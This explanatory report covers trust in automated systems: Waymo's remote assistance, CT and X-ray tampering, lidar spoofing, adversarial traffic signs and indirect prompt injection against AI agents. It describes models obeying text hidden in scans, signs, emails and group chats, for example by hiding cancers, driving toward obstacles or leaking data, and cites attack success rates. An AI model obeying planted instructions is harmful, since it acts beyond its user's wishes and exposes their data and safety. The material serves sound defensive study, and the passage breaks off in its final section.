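How much a car should trust an agent's answer depends on the agent's error rate and on what the car's own sensors indicate. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 95%, and agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 100. In 1,000 stops, the signals would be active in 950, and agents would wrongly answer "No" in about 9.5 of those. They would correctly answer "No" in 49.5 of the other 50. So after a "No", there is still a 16% chance (9.5 out of 59) that the signals are active and children may be getting on the bus. If the software had put the chance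 of active signals at 50%, the chance after a "No" would be only 1%.

A car that weighed the agent's answer in this way would stay stopped in the first case. Waiting would delay it by a minute at most if the agent was right, whereas driving on could kill a child if the agent was wrong. The possible harm should therefore determine how much evidence the car needs before it moves.

A second agent could give the car more evidence, but might make the same mistake if they looked at the same video. A message from the bus would be more independent. School Bus Fleet describes HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, a product that lets buses send warnings to approaching vehicles. Such messages could also fail or be out of date, so the car should not treat a missing warning as permission to pass.

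Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice is more convincing for some questions than for others. If a remote agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors provide a separate reason to reject it. But a car asks whether a school bus has active signals because its sensors have left the matter unclear, so it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. Asking would be of little use if the car rejected every answer that contradicted its own estimate.

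### Advice or driving

Waymo maintains that its remote agents only advise and that its software makes every driving decision. Even if an agent gives a wrong answer, the car should brake for a child who steps in front of it. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision and that he is confident Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers are.

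Human drivers often break this law. They drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and the vast majority of the thousands that Austin's schools reported that year. But human drivers also far outnumber Waymo's cars. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times the human rate. A firm comparison would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

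Koopman's main criticism concerns responsibility. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a tram driver who controls only the accelerator and brake. The company moves the driver to a remote office, then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Later a computer takes over and prompts the person only when it can't determine whether a light is red or green. Finally, the company changes the person's job title from driver to assistant. At every stage, a person who presses "go" at a red light sends the tram through it, but after the last change the company can claim that no human was driving.

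Koopman cites a similar real case from January 2024, in which a Waymo ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider lost control and fell. The operator's job title also matters to anyone who is hurt, because in the US they can sue a careless driver for negligence, but a product defect claim is more expensive and harder to win.

Koopman is right that the agent's answer determined whether the car in Austin moved. Answering differs from steering the car, as Waymo says, but that difference doesn't establish who is responsible. A hospital is responsible for the values its nurses enter, even when software calculates the dose. Similarly, the law could treat an agent's answer as an input and still hold the agent's employer responsible if the answer is careless.

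MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, recommends that companies treat remote assistance as critical to safety until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. Waymo already takes some of the steps this would require. It logs every interaction, checks samples of agents' work, retrains agents every six months and withdraws their certification when they make mistakes. TÜV SÜD, an outside company, audited the programme in 2025.

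Waymo's letter gives no error rates. The company could measure them by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal work. It could report the rates separately for each kind of question, because one mistake in 100 is tolerable for a question about a dirty cabin but not for one about a school bus. It could also check whether agents make more mistakes when the queue is long, since it assesses them on speed as well as accuracy, and a blackout puts the most pressure on them to answer quickly.

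## Deliberate tampering with medical scans and vehicle sensors

The stalled taxis in San Francisco and the wrong answer in Austin were accidents, but some people may want a system to fail. A stranger cannot fake a CT scan as easily as write an email, and as long as that is true, it is a good reason to trust sensor data more. But an attacker can alter the data on the *route* from the sensor to whoever reads them, or alter the *scene* in front of the sensor so that a working sensor records something misleading. Researchers have done both in tests, but none of the studies below documents a real attack on a patient or on a car in traffic.

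### Scans altered between scanner and reader

A hospital scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to a central archive, where radiologists open them. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that software on this route could add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. The software replaced a small block of the scan with generated tissue that matched the surroundings.

The researchers had three radiologists each read the same 80 scans and did not mention tampering. Thirty scans had added tumours, the software had removed every tumour from another 30, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery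 or a biopsy. A prize-winning screening program did no better than the radiologists.

The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for fakes in 20 more scans. Added tumours still deceived them 60% to 70% of the time, and removals 87% to 90% (the paper gives two figures for each). The warning probably helped less with removals because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious. The radiologists also labelled some genuine scans as fake.

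The researchers ran a covert security test in a working hospital to find out whether an attacker could reach the scans, and they intercepted images from a real scanner. The hospital did not encrypt traffic between its imaging machines. The supplier of its archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encryption was "not common practice". Hospitals may have better security now than in 2019, but the tools for making fake scans have also improved.

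### Can radiologists recognise a fake?

Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own software. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write in *MedForge* that people can now add or remove signs of disease by typing a request to an image editor. The team built a collection of such edits, covering 19 conditions, to train a program that detects them.

Radiologists find entirely artificial X-rays hard to recognise. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed anything artificial before the researchers told them about the fakes. Afterwards, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their level of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

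Fakes based on a real image are even harder to detect, and they are closer to what an attacker inside a hospital would produce. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to judge whether chest X-rays were real. The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes that AI models made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those based on a healthy person's X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake.

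These rates would make visual checks useless as a routine defence. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 is a fake of the harder kind. Among 100,000 X-rays, radiologists would catch three or four of the ten fakes and wrongly flag about 7,600 genuine images, which is more than 2,200 false alarms for every fake caught. A detection program would have the same problem unless its false alarm rate were extremely low.

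Erasing an abnormality does not always hide it, though. In interim results from *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), a radiologist still reported the abnormality in 13 of 29 images after one general-purpose tool had erased it, and in 16 of 26 after another. Some of these reports may have been lucky guesses, because the same radiologist reported an abnormality in 5 of 29 images that had never contained one. Even so, general-purpose tools seem to leave traces that the purpose-built software of 2019 did not.

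### Text hidden in medical images

A *vision-language model* takes in pictures and text together, so it can read any words that appear in a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such words could make a model overlook cancer. They used CT scans, ultrasound images, skin photographs, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 simulated attacks, they added text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the image itself, in an earlier image or in the written request.

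| Model | Cancers missed without added text | Cancers missed with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some versions of the text were tiny or so faint that a person would probably overlook them. These worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective on the Claude models. The researchers also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, which did not help. Instructing the model to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but had little effect on the other models.

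All four models date from 2024, and even without an attack they missed too many cancers for a hospital to rely on them. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues put misleading text into 100 clips of surgical video. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the four models they tested, and from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally gave a useful warning about inconsistent text in the video. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

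This attack is a form of prompt injection, which attackers more often attempt through web pages and email. It leaves the tumour visible in the image, whereas Mirsky and colleagues' software removed tumours from the image.

### False lidar returns

Attackers can tamper with a car's sensors without touching the car or its network. Many driverless cars use *lidar*, which measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back. A stronger laser aimed at the sensor can override those reflections, making a real object disappear or a false one appear in the sensor's data.

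Until recently, researchers had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing mostly on stationary sensors a few metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) spoofed the sensor on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, using equipment that could aim at the car from 110 metres away. In at least 96% of attempts, they kept an object hidden until the vehicle was 20 metres from it, which is the braking distance at that speed.

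A person drove the vehicle in the high-speed tests. In a test at 5 km/h, Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used self-driving program, and it hit a dummy car that its software had failed to detect. The experiments took place at night on a private road. They are strong evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory, but they don't establish how often it would succeed in traffic, where other vehicles could block the beam.

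Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can reject light from other sources, but this helps only partly. Sato and colleagues developed an attack that uses knowledge of the lidar's timing to hide an object, and it succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. If the object then became visible, a car at 60 km/h would have about 1.2 seconds before it had to brake. Lidar makers cannot simply use more elaborate marks, because these need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

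False returns can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its position. Many driverless cars locate themselves by matching lidar data to a detailed map. In tests on real vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use ordinary mirrors, rather than a laser, to redirect a lidar's beams so that objects appear or vanish. Marking the pulses doesn't prevent this, because the returning light is the car's own. The evidence that this causes dangerous driving comes from simulation. *ATLAS* (2026) is a collection of more than 460,000 lidar scans with simulated attacks. It uses driving data published by Waymo, but it is not evidence of how Waymo's cars would respond.

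### Signs that mislead a camera

For years researchers have made stickers and posters that cause software to miss a traffic sign or detect one that isn't there, but most tested them on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of the best-known methods for hiding signs on four recent production cars, driving at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 failed completely. The other two worked in all three attempts, both against the same car's stop sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

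One reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it, even if the sign was then out of sight for a minute. Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and each check has a 90% chance of missing an altered sign. The alteration works only if all ten checks miss the sign, which happens 35% of the time if the checks are independent (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even if each check has just a 10% chance of detecting it, it succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

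In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that people see as advertisements or graffiti but software detects as traffic signs. The pictures worked in 97% of trials on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. The consequences depend on how the car responds. If it only displays the sign, the driver can ignore it. A car that brakes for stop signs by itself might stop suddenly in fast traffic, as it did every time in the researchers' simulation.

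A sign can also carry a written command. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a vision-language model looks at the road and decides what a vehicle should do. The researchers placed an obstacle in front of a small robot car, along with a printed instruction to proceed. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 88% of trials when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving was safe. InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, ordered the car forward less often when there was a sign (54% and 42%, compared with 17% without one).

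Not every sign worked, and the researchers had to search for effective wording and colours. They did not test a production car. But the weakness will matter more if car makers let such models control driving, because the ability to interpret a handwritten detour notice also exposes a model to malicious signs.

### Who can tamper, and how many systems they reach

| Tampering | Access needed | Reach of one attempt | Most realistic test |
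|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scan | A place on the hospital's network | One scan, or many if the software stays in place | Interception in a working hospital |
| Text in a medical image | Contact with the image or request before the model receives it | One image, or many if the attacker controls a shared step | Simulation |
| False lidar returns from a laser | Specialist equipment with a clear view of the car | Usually one car at a time | Private road |
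| Altered or fake traffic sign | A place beside the road, or on something that moves along it | Every passing car with vulnerable software | Production cars, including tests in a car park |
| Written command | A place in the camera's view | Every passing vehicle that uses a vulnerable model | Small robot car |

Someone with a laser has to stand near the road, risks being seen, and can usually mislead only one car at a time. This keeps the chance of a wrong action (*p*) low for ordinary journeys. These limits offer less protection against altered signs, which can keep misleading cars after the attacker has left, and against attacks on hospital networks, where one intruder could alter thousands of scans without going near a scanner.

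Sometimes the attacker already has access to the images. According to Clusmann and colleagues, hospitals routinely receive images from outside clinics, some of them on unprotected discs. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that patients might alter their own scans to claim insurance money. A claimant who sends an X-ray of a broken wrist directly to an insurer does not need to get into a hospital network. The insurer should treat that X-ray with more suspicion than one from the hospital's archive, even if the two files look identical. The level of suspicion should depend on who could have changed the scene or handled the data afterwards.

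The lack of documented attacks is only mildly reassuring, because attacks could be mistaken for ordinary errors. A hospital that treated a patient based on an altered scan would probably record a misdiagnosis, and few people would think to check the file for tampering. A car that braked for a disguised advertisement might seem to have a software fault.

### Signing data at the device

The most direct defence for the route is a *digital signature*. When a scanner takes an image, it uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the file. If an intruder changes even a single pixel, the code no longer fits, and the intruder cannot compute a new one without the secret key.

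Digitally signing scans is far better than asking radiologists to spot fakes, since it works however convincing the fake is and costs almost nothing per image. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already allows signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive that used them. In 2026, the researchers whose study RSNA describes were still recommending signatures, along with invisible watermarks, which suggests that they are not yet routine.

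A signature protects a file only from the time the device signs it until somebody checks it. It does not help if an intruder controls the scanner, steals its key, or alters the picture inside the program that displays it. Ordinary steps such as compressing a file also invalidate the signature, so hospitals would need to sign the file again after each one. Otherwise, staff would see frequent warnings about harmless changes and learn to ignore the warnings. A valid signature from an outside clinic shows that the file came from that clinic, but the file would still contain any text that someone there added before signing it.

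For cars, signatures do not stop these attacks. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that physical attacks bypass authentication and encryption by acting before the data reach them. A camera could sign every image of a fake stop sign, and each signature would be valid. The same is true of the lasers, mirrors and written commands.

### Checking one sensor against another

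Tampering with the scene calls for a second source of evidence. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger way to mislead a vehicle about its position and a defence against it. The defence compares the lidar's estimate with the vehicle's own motion sensors. A sudden sideways movement that appears in the lidar data but not in the motion sensor readings indicates a problem. In the paper's tests, this method detected the attack and limited the error in position. However, motion sensors accumulate small errors, so a car cannot rely on them for long. An attacker who shifted the estimated position very slowly might also be harder to detect.

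The benefit of having several sensors depends on what the car does when they disagree. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on vehicles, false lidar data lead to a collision when the software gives lidar the most weight. A camera that detects a truck is of little use if the software disregards it. A car that slowed down whenever two sensors disagreed would be less likely to hit an object hidden from one of them, but an attacker could then stop the car by making one sensor detect an object that isn't there. Stopping is usually less dangerous than hitting a truck, except on a motorway.

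An attacker can also choose a method that misleads both sensors, such as placing a mirror that reflects both laser pulses and visible light. In normal driving, the sensors fail together by chance, as when fog blinds both, so the rate of these failures is a poor guide to how the sensors would perform under attack.

The best second source for checking a sign may be a curated record, such as a map. Lidar can detect a flat panel but generally cannot read it, whereas a map can show that a junction has no stop sign. Maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary signs, so a car should not dismiss every sign missing from its map. It could respond to such a sign by slowing down gently instead of braking hard. A written command to proceed is easier to deal with, because no sign should override a lidar that detects an obstacle ahead.

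Similarly, a doctor can check a scan against an earlier one or order a biopsy before major surgery. A second scan is weaker evidence if it travels over the same network, because software that altered the first could alter the second.

### When a human reviewer helps

A person can catch tampering that affects software but not human eyes. The lidar attacks use infrared light, so a driver would still see the truck that the lidar missed. People see an advertisement where the software detects a stop sign. Text in a scan does not stop a radiologist from seeing the tumour, which is why Clusmann and colleagues recommend that doctors double-check critical decisions.

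Human review works only if the reviewer looks at the original evidence. Because of automation bias, a radiologist who first reads the model's report of a healthy liver may give the scan less attention, so it would be safer to read the scan first. A driverless car has no driver to look at the road, and a truck that its sensors have missed won't trigger a request for remote help.

When an altered scan also deceives people, adding a reviewer helps little. The unwarned radiologists in the 2019 experiment caught only a tenth of the removals (*d* = 0.1). A second radiologist would look at the same false picture and probably reach the same conclusion. The patient is in as much danger as when a model follows hidden text. A hospital can deal with hidden text by having a radiologist read the scan independently, but for an altered scan it needs a signature check or a test that does not depend on the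 image.

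## Instructions hidden in the text that AI agents read

Hidden instructions are easier to deliver than an altered scan, and they can do more than a false reading because they can change the task a language-model agent carries out. If insulin-dosing software receives a glucose value of 8.5 instead of 5.8, it calculates the wrong dose, but no number in that field could make it send the patient's records to a stranger.

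### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. The software around the model adds markers to distinguish the operator's rules, the user's request and text from tools such as a web browser. Developers then train the model to give the operator's rules the most weight and text from tools the least. The trained model strongly tends to follow this ranking, but it can still obey instructions in text from a tool. In an ordinary database program, a programmer can put a customer's name in a slot whose contents the program will never run as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it has to interpret text in order to use it.

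An agent can't ignore every instruction in third-party text. Emails ask people to reply by Friday, and a user may want the agent to follow the installation steps on a web page. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to carry out, and an attacker will try to write one that looks like those. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, call software environments "mixed-trust by default", because the user's wishes and an attacker's text can arrive in the same stream.

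Suppose a user has given an agent access to her email and calendar. A restaurant's newsletter includes a line telling AI assistants to book a tasting on Friday at noon. A harmless attack could then go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the day's email.
2. The agent uses its email tool to fetch twelve messages, including the newsletter.
3. The software adds the messages to the operator's rules and the user's request, and passes all of it to the model.
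4. The model should write a summary, which might mention the tasting. Instead it treats the restaurant's line as part of its task and asks the calendar tool to add an event.
5. The calendar checks that the request comes from an account with permission. It does, because the agent uses the user's own account, so the event appears.

Nobody stole a password, and the email and calendar programs worked as they should. The agent had access to the calendar that the restaurant lacked. If the agent could also send messages or pay bills, the same five steps could leak private email or move money. The possible loss (*L* in the test for when review is worthwhile) therefore depends on everything the agent has permission to do, not only on the task the user had in mind. Even a request for a summary is risky if the agent can use a dangerous tool while it reads.

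### Whose words the agent is reading

An agent's text comes from several sources, and a stranger's words can get into all of them:

| Source | Usual author | How a stranger's words can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The company that runs the agent | The company copies in outside material, such as another firm's description of a tool |
| The user's own words | The user | The user copies a ready-made request from a website |
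| Text the user pastes | Anyone | It arrives inside the user's message |
| Third-party text from a tool | Anyone | Any web page, email or shared file can contain it |
| The agent's earlier messages and notes | The model | The agent repeats something it read, then relies on it later |

"User-supplied text" covers both the second and third rows, so it is too coarse a category for deciding what to trust. When a user types "summarise this" and pastes in a stranger's email, the software can identify who sent the message but not who wrote each sentence. Only the request should carry the user's authority. A program could provide a separate box for outside material, but users will not always use it.

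Suppose only staff can write to a company's customer database, so an agent that reads it sees only what employees have entered. Then the company adds a web form that saves customers' delivery notes to the same database. The database has the same name and the same security, but anyone who places an order can now write text that the agent will read. The risk depends on who can write to each field, and that can change without anyone telling the people who run the agent.

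Other AI agents can also write these instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could reach a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve access it should not give. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. The newer GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that a model can obey text that has no claim to its user's authority.

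### From a 2023 warning to products in use

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that attackers could take control of applications built on language models, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing instructions in outside content. Most of these applications could do little at the time besides produce text, but the researchers warned that the danger would grow as developers connected models to more tools, which developers have since done.

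EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes that the flaw could expose data with no action by the user. According to Aim Labs, whose security researchers found the flaw, the user did not have to open the attacker's email or click a link. Copilot could retrieve the email by itself when the user later asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft already had a filter to detect hidden instructions, but the researchers got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published its account, and said the flaw had affected no customers.

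OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name that the company built to find weaknesses in its own models. In a case study from July 2026, GPT-Red attacked a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red attempted ten data-theft tasks that were not in its training. It got the agent to send out sensitive data in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when simply told to attack, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

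Neither case involved a known victim. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a widely used product, and a company carried out the Codex attack to test its own agent. As with altered scans, though, a real attack could look like an ordinary mistake.

### The same instructions through different channels

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found that third-party text was much more dangerous through some channels than others, which suggests that an agent should not treat it all as one class. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to their own accounts and files, on a real server. They gave it working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. All the accounts belonged to the researchers.

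The test has 169 cases. Each combines a channel, a way of presenting the instruction and a harmful goal, such as forwarding a summary of private email or turning off a firewall. An attack counted as a success only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked sent emails, transactions and changed settings.

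| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | File on the agent's own server (50) | Link to a code repository (4) | Public web tutorial (50) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
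| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

The group-chat result came from how OpenClaw labeled messages. Zhao and colleagues inspected its code and found that it marked messages from anyone in a group as the user's own words, while it marked emails and web pages as tool results. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent instructions with the user's authority, even though the same stranger could not message it privately. All five models failed every time, which suggests that a better model would not have helped much.

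The marker may not explain the whole difference, because the group messages gave the agent a direct order while the emails used ten other forms of deception. The comparison between emails, files and tutorials is fairer, since all three used the same ten forms and five goals. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 4% of the time through the tutorial, 9% through email and 25% through the file.

The file was a to-do list, so the models had some reason to expect instructions in it. But many people would consider a file on the agent's own server internal data, and four of the five models were easier to mislead through the file than through email. With those four models, an operator who filtered email but trusted local files would have left the riskier channel unguarded.

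Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding much from the four repository cases. They also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The gap between 0% and 100% for a single model is too large for chance to explain.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The researchers also built a defence for OpenClaw that filters incoming text and checks each tool request against fixed rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues say they tailored it to the attacks in their own test, so it is unclear how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

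Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically after trying a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored their attacks to each defence. They used several automated methods that try an attack, measure how close it came and adjust it, and also recruited people to attack by hand. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

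A defence may pass a fixed test because it has learned to recognise the wording of known attacks, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. Security engineers had the same problem with spam filters and antivirus programs long before language models.

Real attackers have some disadvantages that these researchers did not. A person who emails an agent may never learn why the attack failed, and each attempt risks drawing attention. But attackers can often practise in private on the same public model and send the email only once it works. The adaptive result is therefore a better guide for widely available models than for an agent with unusual, secret defences, though even secret defences leak over time.

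Developers have responded by training models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red, an automated attacker, for successful attacks and trains its other models to resist them. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack, in which the attacker's text is in the user's message. According to The Hacker News, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The method works on attacks that GPT-Red finds, but GPT-5.1 was vulnerable to this class of attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

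### Attack rates in 2026

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks probably succeed less often because the markers settle most of these cases, since the operator's rules outrank the user's message. In an indirect attack, the model has to use a text without obeying it.

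The indirect rate fell 18-fold, to 0.21%, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. However, OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it uses for this test. The choice of model also matters. Cross gives a resistance of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, a failure rate of almost 3%.

A test by an outside security company, Gray Swan, is more informative. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. A paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes, describes a large one. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its contests. With 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attack succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test reused attacks from earlier in the year, so an attacker who adapted to Astra would probably do better.

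The most detailed figures on Anthropic's models by number of attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer the company's strongest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. *LivePI* gives an outside figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's stored attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
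| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's stored attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
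| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *LivePI*, all channels | 1 per case | 29.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 coding and interface figures come from VentureBeat. The tests differ too much to rank the models. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models that may resist prompt injections better.

The results for Opus 4.6 are the most useful because several groups tested the same model in different settings. It resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it worked through a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts had a better than even chance of succeeding, despite safeguards. In *LivePI*, one in 50 attacks by email succeeded, as did every attack by group message. In a public challenge, people tried to make an email assistant based on Opus 4.6 reveal secrets, and 6,000 attempts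 failed.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, takes the challenge as a sign that training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against using such an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The arithmetic supports his caution. If all future attempts resembled the 6,000 in the challenge, one could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 would succeed. But a more skilled attacker's attempts would not resemble them, so this estimate would not apply.

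### Why an average describes an attacker poorly

A success rate per attempt looks much less reassuring once an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 1%, one attempt in 100 succeeds on average. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For an even chance, the attacker needs 69 attempts. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the attacker would need about 330, which is an improvement, but a computer can easily send that many emails.

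The Opus 4.5 figures show that real attempts are not independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts keep failing in the hard ones. Users whose agents are in those scenarios would be safer, but other users would be more exposed because the weakness is concentrated where an attacker can find it.

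Two hypothetical agents both fail 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of failing in any situation. The second always fails in one situation out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who tries 100 situations at random has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against either agent. After that, each new attack on the first agent still has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who has found the second agent's weak spot can succeed every time.

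OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 was closer to the second kind. Its overall rate of 10.7% comes from 18 successful attacks, including all 15 of those tried through group chat. The average depends on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. If they had written 50 group-chat cases and all had succeeded, the overall rate would have been 26%. An attacker would choose the group chat whichever average was reported.

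The biggest difference between text from strangers and the errors in earlier cases is that an attacker chooses the channel, the moment and the victim, and can reuse whatever works. A nurse who miscopies a glucose value does not choose the patient whom the mistake will harm most, so an average error rate is a fair guide to the harm from such mistakes next week, but it is a less reliable guide to the harm from attacks. Thousands of people may rely on agents with the same model and software, so an email that works on one agent can work on many at once, much as one fault affected millions of glucose sensors.

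TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the chance of a breach in real use. That chance also depends on how many people attack and how hard they try, which no laboratory test can measure.

The uncertainty affects how much human review is worth. Suppose 15 hostile emails reach an agent that performs as Astra did in Gray Swan's test, with an 8.5% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose also that a reviewer catches half of the wrong actions and each review costs $2. Reviewing the agent's response to all 15 would cost $30, which is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost more than about $700. But the user doesn't know which emails are hostile. If the 15 are among 3,000, the user would have to spend $6,000 to review every response, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than about $141,000. Nearly all of those reviews would cover harmless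 summaries. Review becomes affordable again if people review only the few cases in which the agent, after reading a stranger's text, tries to send data or spend money.

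## Human approval that depends on where an agent's data came from

For people to review only the actions that follow a stranger's text, the software has to detect when an agent has been exposed to such text. It can do this by checking what the agent is able to read and do. Labeling each piece of data and tracking it through the agent's work is more precise.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb for developers. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

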